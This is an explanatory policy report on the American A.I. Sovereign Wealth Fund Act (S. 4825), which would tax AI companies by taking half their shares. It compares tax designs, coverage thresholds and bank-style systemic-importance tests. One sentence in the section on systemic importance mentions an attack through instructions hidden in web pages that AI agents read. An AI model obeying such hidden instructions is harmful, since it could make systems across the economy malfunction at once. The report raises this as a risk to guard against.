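# Excise Taxes on Systemically Important AI Companies: Design Options and the Case For and Against

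## What is an excise tax on systemically important AI companies?

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) as S. 4825. The Act would impose an "excise tax on systemically important AI activity" on any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models, AI data centers, the hardware inside them or advanced robotics. Each company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the government held 50 percent of it.

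Other lawmakers and researchers would rather collect cash, through taxes on AI revenue, electricity, windfall profits or tokens, the small units of text AI companies use to bill customers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who would pay and lists ten under AI companies and their products. No government appears to levy such a tax on AI developers yet. The nearest American case is in Virginia, where lawmakers approved a tax on data centers' electricity use. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, believe it is the first of its kind in the country. Arguments about what a tax on the developers themselves would do therefore rely on bill texts, economic theory and the record of taxes on other industries.

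### Base, rate and burden

An excise tax applies to only one kind of product, activity or privilege, unlike an income tax or a general sales tax. A familiar example is the federal tax on motor fuel, which drivers pay at the pump and the government spends on highways.

The tax base is the quantity that the government taxes. For motor fuel it is gallons, and for S. 4825 it is shares. Gross receipts, meaning all the money a business takes in from sales before it deducts its costs, only determine which companies owe the tax. A company with $201 million in AI receipts and one with $50 billion would owe the same fraction of their shares. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) incorrectly describes the bill as taxing gross receipts. Sanders would place the tax among the excises in the Internal Revenue Code, but economically it is closer to a tax on capital,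 since the amount owed depends on who owns the company and not on how much AI it sells.

The two main kinds of rate are a fixed charge per unit and a percentage of value, known as an "ad valorem" rate. The choice between them matters a good deal when prices are falling. Suppose a government taxes tokens that sell for $2 per million. A charge of ten cents per million tokens and a tax of 5 percent of the price would be equal at first. If competition then pushes the price down to 50 cents, the percentage tax shrinks to two and a half cents, while the fixed charge stays at ten cents, which is now a fifth of the price.

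In economics, the incidence of a tax refers to who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who sends the money to the government. An AI company that owes a token tax may raise its subscription prices by the same amount, so its customers bear the tax. If higher prices would drive customers away, its shareholders bear the tax instead, or its staff do through lower pay.

A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, makes a company pay for the harm it imposes on others. The British economist Arthur Pigou set out the reasoning in 1920, with factory smoke among his examples. A factory owner who pays for coal but not for the damage its smoke does to the neighbors burns too much. A tax on each ton equal to the damage from burning one more ton makes the owner take that damage into account. Setting such a tax requires an estimate of the damage. Faivre and Cen concede that for catastrophic risks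 from the most capable AI models, both the probability and the expected harm are speculative, so there is no firm estimate on which to base a corrective tax on those risks.

Economic rent is profit above what was needed to attract the investment or effort. If investors would have paid for a new model in the hope of a 10 percent return, and it returns 30 percent, the extra 20 points are rent. Economists tend to like a tax on those points alone because it would not have stopped the investment. There is reason to expect rent in AI, since Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find that making general-purpose AI models has large economies of scale, which favor a few big producers. But Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, warn that such windfalls are hard to capture and that real revenue may be years away. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic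 and xAI are not profitable, so a tax on their excess profits would collect nothing for now. A tax on their shares could raise money sooner, because share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect later. In Senate remarks on June 1, which Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Sanders said he would tax the companies' stock, which he called far more valuable than their profits.

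### Money, conduct and control

People want to tax AI companies for three reasons: to raise money and share it out, to change what the companies do, and to give the public a say in running them. Bernie Sanders wants all three. In a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his Senate office promised a yearly payment of more than $1,000 to every American, the power to "slow it down", and a public commission that would use its votes to block harmful company decisions. Reason magazine objected to putting a new regulatory regime inside a tax bill. One motive for combining them is that a tax can pass the Senate with a simple majority under reconciliation, the procedure for budget and tax bills, while most regulation cannot.

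Faivre and Cen list correction, redistribution and the funding of oversight as the purposes of an AI tax, but not public control. Ramzanali includes public control, at least in the sense that taxes can check concentrated power, and he lists public ownership among his 34 options. Redistribution requires far more money than oversight. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that houses the government's center for testing AI models, asked Congress for $73 million for its AI work for fiscal 2027. A payment of $1,000 to every American would cost well over $300 billion.

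The purposes can also conflict. Gordon and Patel observe that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks the tax base, and that a tax that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down.

The design of the tax depends on what the government wants from it. Suppose an AI developer runs its own data centers, uses a billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and makes a profit of $3 billion, of which $2 billion would have been enough to attract its investors. A government that wants the company to stop imposing costs on others would tax its electricity at a rate close to the harm. If each kilowatt-hour costs other customers of the grid two cents, the tax is two cents and raises $20 million, a sum that should shrink because the tax works by getting the company to use less electricity. A government that wants revenue would do better to tax the other $1 billion of profit,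 which is rent. A 40 percent tax on that rent raises $400 million but gives the company no reason to use less electricity. A government that wants control would take shares, and the rate would depend on how many votes company law requires to elect directors or block a merger. A 10 percent stake might pay a large dividend without giving the government enough votes to decide anything, and nonvoting shares would pay just as well but give it no control however many it held.

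Whether it matters that a company passes the tax on to customers also depends on the tax's purpose. Faivre and Cen write that a developer facing a tax on the electricity its AI uses might design models that give shorter answers, switch to more efficient algorithms, or charge its customers more. Higher prices serve the purpose of a tax meant to reduce AI use if customers respond by using less. But if the tax is meant to share the owners' gains with the public, passing it on means that the public funds its own dividend through higher prices.

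### The choices in a design

Faivre and Cen, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, break the design of a tax on AI companies into a sequence of decisions. The objective comes first because it shapes the rest. The next decisions are the base, the taxpayer, the instrument (the legal form, such as an excise or a profits tax), the rate, the exemptions and the use of the revenue. Faivre and Cen do not recommend a single design. They thank Senator Elizabeth Warren's office for comments. The table applies their scheme to S. 4825 and to an electricity excise of the kind they discuss.

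| Choice | S. 4825 | Electricity excise on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Share AI wealth, gain public control, be able to slow AI down | Make data centers bear costs they push onto other utility customers |
| Base | Shares outstanding | Kilowatt-hours used |
| Taxpayer | Companies above $200 million a year in AI receipts | Data-center operators |
| Instrument | Excise, payable in new shares | Excise, payable in cash |
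| Rate | Enough shares to give the Treasury 50 percent | Cents per kilowatt-hour, near the local harm |
| Exemptions | Companies at or below the receipts line | Possibly electricity for work unrelated to AI |
| Use of revenue | Payments and services for the public | Grid upgrades, relief on local bills |

Small differences in the tax base can produce quite different behavior. Taxing the electricity a data center uses rewards efficiency, whereas taxing the capacity it reserves from the utility rewards steady, predictable demand. Faivre and Cen give the subtler example of a tax credit for AI companies that pay the writers and artists whose work they train on. If the credit depends on the total amount paid, companies will sign a few large licensing deals, but if it depends on the number of people paid, they will make many small payments.

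A tax on "training" without further qualification would also reach the many businesses that take a large developer's finished model and train it a little further for their own field. It might lead a hospital supplier, for example, to use a general model where an adapted one would serve patients better. The law also determines where the revenue goes. When California voters raised the tobacco tax in 2016, they directed part of the money to prevention lessons in schools. Without a similar clause, the proceeds of an AI tax could end up in the general budget, even if its sponsors had promised otherwise.

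### What "systemically important" means

The term "systemically important" comes from bank regulation. During the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders asked for a way to identify institutions whose collapse would bring down others. In 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, defined a systemically important institution as one whose disorderly failure would badly disrupt the financial system and the economy because of its size, complexity and ties to other institutions (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Identifying Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions*, 2014). Governments feel bound to rescue such a bank, and a bank that expects a rescue can take bigger risks. In *Ending Too-Big-To-Fail*, the Financial Stability Board prescribes more capital to absorb losses, closer supervision, and plans for winding up the institution without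 exposing taxpayers to the losses.

To decide whether a bank is systemically important, regulators look at its size, its connections to other institutions, the availability of substitutes, its cross-border business and its complexity, according to the Congressional Research Service. The resulting score determines how much extra capital the bank must hold. Size carried 20 percent of the weight in the test that the Reserve Bank of Australia set out.

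The parallel with AI is that much of the economy could come to depend on the same few systems. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine one AI system that hundreds of millions of people, companies and government agencies use, and that handles billions of dollars of commerce each day. A single successful attack, for instance through instructions hidden in web pages that AI agents read, could make systems across the economy malfunction at the same time. They conclude that regulators should supervise the large developers as companies, much as they supervise banks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes the same exposure in finance, where banks and insurers that each make a reasonable choice of supplier can end up relying on the same few models, a shared weakness that none of them can see from its own position. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*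 (2026) argues more generally that a company's obligations should grow with its systemic importance.

Another worry is that governments will bail out failing AI companies. OpenAI raised the idea of a government "backstop", though its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon toned down that talk. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* later argued that AI developers still have a strategic interest in seeming too big to fail. New Consensus, a policy group, has proposed the label "Systemically Important Technology Institutions" and suggested turning failed AI providers into public research utilities.

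The EU's AI Act uses a similar term, "systemic risk", but applies it to models rather than companies. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, the law presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A model could exceed that threshold before anyone depended on the company that made it.

S. 4825 uses the European number in its definition of AI services and takes the phrase "systemically important" in its title from bank regulation. But its test for a covered company depends on line of business and receipts, not on whether the company has substitutes or how interconnected it is. The provision closest in spirit to bank regulation forbids using the new fund's money to rescue an insolvent AI company. The tax itself would not make a company more resilient, because shares issued for nothing bring in no capital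 to absorb losses. The bill's findings justify the tax by arguing that AI draws its value from humanity's books, code, art and conversation, so the public should share in the wealth. That argument does not depend on whether an AI company's failure could hurt anyone else.

### From robot taxes to the bills of 2026

The debate began with factory machines. An employer who replaces a worker with a robot stops paying payroll tax on that job, and payroll tax funds pensions and health care. In 2018 the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider asked whether robots should pay taxes. Other writers cited by Faivre and Cen considered taxing workers and machines equally, or even treating robots as taxable persons. Skeptics replied that nobody could define a robot well enough to tax one. The South Korean policy that became known as the first "robot tax" concerned a tax credit for investment in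 automation, not a tax on robots themselves.

With generative AI, the argument moved from factory equipment to public finances as a whole. By 2025, the legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz were arguing for taxes payable in equity, which would make the public a part-owner of generative AI companies. Theirs is the academic idea closest to Sanders's bill. In January 2026, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood surveyed possible tax bases, including consumption, rents, computing power and tokens. They were concerned that a shift of income from wages to capital would reduce federal revenue even as the economy grew, because about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. Korinek has since joined Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch*.

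OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund with a stake in AI, and Anthropic suggested national sovereign wealth funds, which are investment funds that a state owns on behalf of its people. S. 4825 cites both proposals in its findings as industry support, although a company can favor such a fund without agreeing to give it half its shares. President Trump had ordered work on a federal sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, without mentioning AI. Leddy quotes an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute who says that no formal fund exists.

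Alongside Sanders's bill, several Democratic senators made proposals that would raise cash. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" for workers and infrastructure, and Warren has called for an AI tax with data centers' energy use in mind. Senator Ron Wyden would add an excise tax on new data centers and reduce their tax breaks. By October 2026, the old complaint about payroll had returned. Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, relays a New York Times interview in which Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called for taxes on AI and robots because the present system puts human workers at a disadvantage against machines.

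## Which companies would count as systemically important?

S. 4825 sets its threshold at $200 million a year in AI receipts, although Bernie Sanders's Senate office presents the bill as a tax on the stock of "the biggest AI companies". The threshold is low enough to cover a maker of warehouse robots with $201 million in sales, as well as Anthropic, which investors recently valued at $965 billion according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026).

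### The $200 million test

Only receipts from AI lines of business count toward the threshold. Under the U.S. Senate text, receipts must "exceed" $200 million and come "from such trades or businesses", so Reason is wrong to describe the threshold as "at least" $200 million from all sources. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in grocery sales and $50 million in machine sales from its robotics division would fall below the threshold.

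However, a "trade or business" is broader than a single product. The bill covers any business "engaged in activities related to" AI and counts that business's receipts. Suppose a cloud company earns $60 million from renting out AI chips and $180 million from ordinary web hosting, and runs the two together. If they are separate businesses, the company is well under the threshold, but if they are one business, all $240 million may count. The bill does not define "related to" and leaves the details to Treasury regulations.

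The bill would also make each covered company split its AI business from the rest of the company, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. In *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, Axios doubts that a large, integrated technology company can draw that boundary, and compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998.

The bill adds up the receipts of companies under common control so that a company can't stay under the $200 million threshold by splitting itself into smaller ones. It uses the test in section 52 of the tax code, which generally combines companies when one owns more than half of another or when the same few people control both. If a parent's two subsidiaries earn $120 million and $90 million from AI, their combined receipts are $210 million, and both subsidiaries exceed the threshold. A subsidiary with only $5 million in AI receipts would also exceed it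 if the rest of its group earned enough.

A minority stake does not cause two companies' receipts to be combined, so a cloud company that owns 30 percent of an AI lab is counted separately from the lab. A listed company could also spin off an AI division to its thousands of shareholders. The two companies' future receipts would probably no longer be combined, because no small group would control both.

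The bill borrows a method that scales up a new company's receipts to a full year if its first year is short, so a company that took in $80 million in its first four months would probably count as having $240 million. The bill does not average receipts across years, so one exceptional contract could push a company over the threshold. It also does not adjust the threshold for inflation.

### Data centers, chips, models and robots

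S. 4825 lists four kinds of AI business. Its definition of an AI data center covers any site where someone develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A site with no AI in it also qualifies if its maximum capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it either cools its hardware with liquid or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Twenty megawatts would power a thousand such racks, not counting cooling.

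These features are typical of AI facilities, and an inspector can check them without knowing what the computers are doing. Other facilities can have them too. A 25-megawatt cloud facility that hosts payroll software and video streaming would qualify if some of its racks could draw 20 kilowatts. So would a 30-megawatt bitcoin mine that submerges its machines in cooling fluid.

"AI computing infrastructure" covers chips, and products containing chips, that "will be used" in an AI data center or to train or run models at scale. This includes processors, memory, servers, storage and networking equipment, so the companies that make them could be taxed. Because the definition builds on the one for data centers, disk drives sold to the payroll-software facility would count too. A chipmaker that sells through distributors may not know where its products end up. To help Treasury trace these sales,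 the bill would require buyers whose AI purchases exceed a threshold, currently just over $30 million a year, to report what they bought and from whom.

"AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations. "Distributing" could include a cloud company that offers other developers' models to its customers. The definition of advanced robotics has no compute threshold and covers any mechanical system that uses AI to work at least partly without direct human control, for commercial or industrial purposes. A self-steering tractor appears to fit, but a household robot vacuum probably does not.

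Reason names Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell as companies that would owe the tax. The text supports the list, since Nvidia and Dell sell computing infrastructure and driverless cars fit the definition of advanced robotics. Waymo would not need $200 million in receipts of its own, because Alphabet controls it and has AI receipts far above that threshold. Axios adds Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX.

Faivre and Cen explain why a drafter might cover so much. An AI product passes through a chain of companies, and the drafter has to choose one or more of them to tax, even though it is difficult to say which activities count as AI. Faivre and Cen give the example of the electricity used to produce search results, which might count as AI-related because people's searches generate data that later trains AI models. S. 4825 taxes nearly every link in the chain, which avoids the need to pick one.

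But gross receipts are a poor guide to importance when the links in the supply chain are so different. A server assembler that buys $180 million of chips and sells the finished machines for $210 million is over the threshold, even though it has added only $30 million of value and its customers could probably find another assembler within weeks. A software lab with $190 million in sales and few outside costs is under the threshold.

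### Lines in other AI laws

Four AI laws already single out advanced models or the companies that make them. None addresses data centers, chip sales or robots.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include test results and the number of users. One criterion, impact on the EU market, comes close to measuring dependence. The Act presumes this impact is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

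California's SB 53 has two tiers, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue from any source the year before. A carmaker with that much revenue that trained one frontier model and never sold it would be a large frontier developer, whereas under S. 4825 only its AI receipts would matter.

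The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* also gives these thresholds for Illinois. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York's act. A cloud company that S. 4825 might tax for distributing a model would therefore have no duties under that act unless it had also trained one.

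State AI laws can cover developers based elsewhere. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds that California's SB 53 is not explicitly limited to developers based in California. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three state laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use.

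New York and Illinois would also use the line to charge large frontier developers a proportional share of the cost of administering each state's law. The fee would cover only the state's expenses, so it would be tiny compared with a tax worth half a company, but it shows that a government can base a charge on compute and revenue thresholds.

| | S. 4825 | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
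|---|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | Companies | Models | Developers |
| Training compute | At least 10^25, for AI services only | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Money | More than $200 million from AI business | None | More than $500 million from all sources, for the heavier duties |
| Chipmakers and data centers | Covered | Outside unless they provide such a model | Outside unless they train such a model |
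| Main consequence | Half the shares | Safety duties | Safety and disclosure duties |

### Why compute thresholds age

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins. But the significance of a given amount of compute changes as the industry develops.

A fixed threshold for training compute would become outdated, partly because developers keep spending more on training. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models today were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that now covers a few leading companies would then include many that are well behind them.

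Better methods cause the opposite problem. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every year. After three years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^24 operations would match one that needed 10^25 at the start, but would fall well below the threshold.

A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, to get much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's legislature tried to address this in a version of its law described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, which counted a distilled model as a frontier model if making it cost more than $5 million in compute. That version also defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, rather than by revenue. The amended law dropped both rules. New York, California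 and Illinois count any compute a developer uses to modify an existing model, but a distilled model is arguably a new one, in which case the compute used to train the large model would not count.

Lawmakers have planned for updates that would probably move the thresholds in opposite directions. S. 4825 requires Treasury to adjust its threshold every year so that it stays equivalent to 10^25 as training becomes more efficient. That threshold should fall, and a growing share of the industry would exceed it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year that keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier", so the state's threshold should rise as the leaders spend more. The state legislature would still have to adopt the recommended changes.

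Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the tax's purpose. If the purpose is to address dangerous capabilities, a falling threshold makes sense, because a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. SB 53's findings acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. But if the purpose is to tax the few companies at the top, a falling threshold would slowly extend the tax to the whole industry.

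An outdated compute threshold would do limited damage under S. 4825, because the bill covers chipmakers, data-center operators and robot makers even if they have no model. Among model developers, the $200 million threshold would probably exclude more companies than the compute threshold does. The dollar figure will also become outdated, and the bill gives Treasury no power to change it. Congress has revised a similar threshold in American bank law. In 2010 it applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion after complaints that the rules covered too many ordinary regional banks.

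### How regulators choose banks

S. 4825 takes its label from banking rules that use several measures rather than one fixed threshold. The score that determines how much extra capital a large bank must hold comes from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors. Size and four other categories each count for 20 percent of the score.

For each measure, supervisors divide a bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total lending and other exposures gets 300 points for size. If it scores 200, 100, 100 and 50 on the other categories, its average is 150. That is above the threshold of 130, so the bank counts as systemically important and must hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can also add a bank that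 scores below the threshold if they judge that its score understates its importance.

Because every score is a share of a total, it does not become outdated the way a compute threshold does. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, no bank's score would change. The list has stayed at around 30 banks.

The United States decides case by case which financial companies other than banks are systemically important. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs, can designate a company if its distress or its activities could threaten the country's financial stability. By law, the council must consider factors such as the company's debts, its ties to other large institutions and its importance as a source of credit. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the secretary, must agree.

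This method can account for facts that a formula would leave out, but it is slow and easy to contest. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. MetLife persuaded a federal judge to overturn its designation in 2016, the council released GE Capital after it sold off much of its business, and by 2018 none of the four was still designated. An AI company that stood to lose half its shares would have much more reason to fight designation than these companies, which faced stricter supervision.

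### What an AI version would measure

A score for AI companies could be calculated the same way as Basel's, but it would need different indicators. The obvious candidates are the capability of a company's models, how much other organizations depend on them, and how quickly those organizations could switch to alternatives.

Capability is the easiest of these criteria to test, though regulators would need new tests whenever models became too capable for the old ones. It is also the weakest indicator of how much others depend on a company. A lab could keep the world's best model for its own research, and its bankruptcy would then interrupt nobody else's work. Capability belongs in the score only if misuse or loss of control counts as a systemic harm alongside business failure.

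Ball and Ramakrishnan had dependence in mind when they imagined one AI system handling billions of dollars of commerce each day. Sales are a weak measure of dependence. A hospital that pays $20,000 a year for a model that sorts emergency patients may depend on it more than an advertising agency that pays $2 million. Much of the dependence is also indirect. A bank that has no contract with a lab may still rely on the lab's model through fraud-detection software it buys from a supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap* found that individual banks and insurers cannot see these shared exposures, so a regulator would have to ask the suppliers.

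The purchase reports in S. 4825 would be a start toward measuring interconnection, because they would show Treasury the largest direct purchases. The bill's coverage test would not use them for that purpose, however, and the reports would not include the hospital's $20,000.

Substitutability depends on how long a switch takes. A company that uses a model to draft marketing copy can move to a competitor in an afternoon, but a bank that has spent months testing a model for lending decisions might have to repeat the tests first. Nvidia may be harder to replace than any one lab, but if it went out of business tomorrow, the chips in its customers' data centers would keep working, whereas a lab's customers would lose the model as soon as the lab switched off its servers.

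A regulator would still have to choose how to weight the criteria, and the results would depend heavily on that choice. Weighting capability heavily would make highly capable labs more likely to be designated even if they had few customers, while a heavy weight on substitutability might put a chipmaker at the top. An advantage of equal weights, which Basel uses, is that the regulator doesn't have to defend a more precise choice.

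### Five companies under each rule

The table applies the rules to five imaginary companies. The last column shows how a regulator might treat them if it designated companies based mainly on how much others depend on them.

| Company | S. 4825 | EU AI Act | Three state laws | Designation for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab with billions in sales and models above 10^26 | Covered | Presumed systemic risk | Large frontier developer | Strong candidate |
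| Large AI chipmaker that trains no large models | Covered | Outside | Outside | Candidate if buyers lack alternatives |
| Startup with $150 million in sales and a model just above 10^25 | Outside | Presumed systemic risk | Outside | Unlikely, unless a vital service relies on it |
| Independent open-weight developer with $10 million in sales and a model above 10^26 | Outside | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier developer, without the heavier duties | Hard to say |
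| Foreign lab with $1 billion in AI sales and models above 10^26 | Covered on a literal reading | Presumed systemic risk if it offers the model in the EU | Large frontier developer if people there can use its models | Possible |

Only the leading lab is classified in much the same way under every definition. EU rules treat the startup as a systemic concern, while California law gives it no special duties. Under S. 4825, one more year of strong growth in AI receipts could require the startup to give up half its shares. It would already owe them if a parent company owned 60 percent of it and had another $60 million in AI receipts.

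An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. Thousands of companies might build on it while the developer earns almost nothing. S. 4825 would not cover this developer. That is reasonable if the regulator is worried about the developer failing, because users who have downloaded the model could keep running it. But if the regulator is worried about flaws in the model, the developer could count as systemically important, because a hidden flaw would be in every copy and nobody could recall them all.

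The bill is unclear about whether it would tax a foreign lab. It applies to "any corporation or partnership," with no limit to American companies, and the $200 million is not restricted to American sales. Yet the bill also has a rule for companies that move abroad. When a foreign company takes over a covered American one, the rule treats the foreign company as American if the American company's old shareholders own more than half of it. The same applies if executives run the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income is there. A company with substantial business in its new home country is exempt from the rule. The drafters would have had less need for this rule if they expected to tax every foreign lab anyway. If the bill covers only American companies and those the rule treats as American, a lab in Paris or Beijing that had never been American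 would owe nothing while competing for the same customers.

### $199 million against $201 million

S. 4825 has an extreme notch, a threshold at which the whole tax falls due at once. Suppose robot makers are worth ten times their yearly sales. A company with $199 million in sales is worth $1.99 billion, and its owners keep all of it. If its sales were $201 million, it would be worth $2.01 billion, but its owners would hold only half after the tax, so the extra $2 million in sales would cost them nearly $1 billion.

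The effect extends well past the threshold. If owners stop at $200 million in sales, their stake is worth $2 billion, and if they cross, sales must reach $400 million before the half they keep is worth as much. A lab that doubles its sales every few months would get there quickly and might barely slow down. A robot maker growing at 5 percent a year would need more than 14 years, so its owners would be better off staying below the threshold by turning away customers, delaying deliveries until January or selling a product line.

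Income tax avoids this by applying a higher rate only to the income above each threshold. A share tax could do something similar by giving the government half of the value that corresponds to receipts above $200 million, and none of the rest. The government's stake would be 50 percent multiplied by the fraction of receipts above $200 million. For a company with $400 million in receipts, that fraction is half, so the stake would be 25 percent.

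| AI receipts | Company value | Owners keep under S. 4825 | Stake under a marginal schedule | Owners keep under a marginal schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $199 million | $1.99 billion | $1.99 billion | 0% | $1.99 billion |
| $201 million | $2.01 billion | $1.005 billion | 0.25% | $2.005 billion |
| $400 million | $4 billion | $2 billion | 25% | $3 billion |
| $2 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | 45% | $11 billion |
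| $50 billion | $500 billion | $250 billion | 49.8% | $251 billion |

Under this schedule, growth always leaves the owners better off, and the government still gets almost half of each of the largest companies. It gets much less of companies just above the threshold, which are the least likely to be systemically important.

A marginal schedule would be more complex. S. 4825 sets the stake at 50 percent once and then only maintains it as the company issues more shares. Under a marginal schedule, Treasury would have to recalculate the stake as receipts grew and collect more shares each time. It would also need a rule for companies that shrink. A government that wanted control would have to wait for it, since its holding would approach half but never reach it.

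The state AI laws and the Basel rules also have notches, but their crude thresholds do little harm because a company that crosses one takes on only paperwork, a fee or a somewhat larger capital requirement. Raising the threshold in S. 4825 to $10 billion would spare the small robot makers, but a company that crossed it would then lose far more money, and the companies near it would be fewer and have better lawyers.

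## How would a tax paid in company shares work?

Under S. 4825, a covered company would pay its tax by creating new shares and giving them to Treasury for nothing. In a simplified example, an AI company worth $10 billion has 1,000 shares, each worth $10 million. Those shares belong to its shareholders, so to give Treasury half the company, it has to issue another 1,000, bringing the total to 2,000. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, uses the same calculation, with 100 shares becoming 200.

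No cash leaves the company. It has the same data centers, staff and bank balance as the day before, so it is still worth $10 billion, at least until investors react to their new co-owner. But each share is now worth only $5 million. Someone with 100 shares used to own 10 percent of the company, worth $1 billion, and now owns 5 percent, worth $500 million. A two-for-one stock split also halves the share price, but existing owners lose nothing because they get the extra shares. Here Treasury gets them, so founders, investment funds and employees with stock all lose half the value of their shares. Cash leaves later only if the company pays dividends, half of which would go to Treasury.

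Under the U.S. Senate text, a company must pay Treasury in shares that match its existing ones "in exact proportion", class by class. Many technology companies have a class with extra votes for the founders. If a company had 800 shares with one vote each and 200 with ten votes each, Treasury would receive another 800 one-vote shares and 200 ten-vote shares. A founder who held all the original ten-vote shares would fall from 71 percent of the votes to 36 percent. The company could not pay in nonvoting stock unless it had no other kind.

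A company's charter usually caps the number of shares it can issue, and raising the cap takes a shareholder vote. Shareholders about to lose half their stake would have good reason to vote no, so the bill orders the company to issue the shares regardless of its charter or bylaws. It also bars the company from paying the tax with shares it has bought back.

### Later share issues and buybacks

A covered company would make one large payment, which Bernie Sanders's Senate office calls a "one-time 50% tax", and would then owe Treasury one more share for each new share it later issued to anyone else. If the company in the example grants 100 shares to its staff, Treasury's 1,000 shares become 47.6 percent of 2,100. The company must then issue 100 more to Treasury, which brings Treasury's holding to 1,100 out of 2,200. Stock options count when employees receive the shares, even if the company promised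 them years before the law passed. Treasury's matching shares do not trigger a further match.

When most companies award shares to staff, every owner's stake shrinks slightly. Here Treasury's stake would stay at half, so the private owners would absorb all of the dilution.

The match also makes it more expensive to raise money. Suppose the company, still worth $10 billion, wants $1 billion from a new investor. The investor knows that Treasury will get an equal number of shares for free, so it will pay only $4.5 million a share. The investor and Treasury each get about 222 shares, and the company is now worth $11 billion. The earlier private owners' shares fall from $5 billion to $4.5 billion, while Treasury's rise from $5 billion to $5.5 billion. In effect, half of every dollar the company raises by selling stock goes to Treasury at the expense of the earlier private owners. An AI lab that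 raises billions every year would face this transfer each time it sold stock, which makes the tax hard to describe as one-time.

Loans, bonds and cash bonuses tied to the share price would not trigger the match, because the bill counts only stock and partnership interests as equity. Companies would therefore have a reason to borrow more and pay staff less in stock.

S. 4825 also does not let buybacks reduce the share count used for the tax. Otherwise, a company could buy back 100 shares, grant 100 to its staff, and argue that it owed nothing because the total hadn't changed. Large technology companies often use buybacks to offset staff awards in this way. Under the bill, the company would still owe Treasury 100 shares, which would give Treasury 1,100 of 2,100 shares, or 52.4 percent. American Action Forum describes the government's stake as permanently fixed at 50 percent, but buybacks from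 private owners would raise it.

The bill is less clear about how this rule applies to the first payment. A company might have bought back 200 of its 1,000 shares the year before, leaving 800. If the 200 shares still count, the company owes 1,000 new shares and Treasury ends up with 55.6 percent. But the same section sets the tax at the number of shares that gives Treasury 50 percent of those outstanding, and repurchased shares are not outstanding. The bill also has no cutoff date for old buybacks. Treasury would have to settle both questions in regulations.

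### Penalties and purchase reports

A company that paid too few shares would owe a penalty equal to the number of new shares needed to give Treasury 60 percent of the company, minus the number it had paid. For example, a company with 1,000 existing shares would have to issue 1,500 new ones to give Treasury 60 percent, since 1,500 is 60 percent of 2,500. If it had paid 800 of the 1,000 shares it owed, the penalty would be 700 shares.

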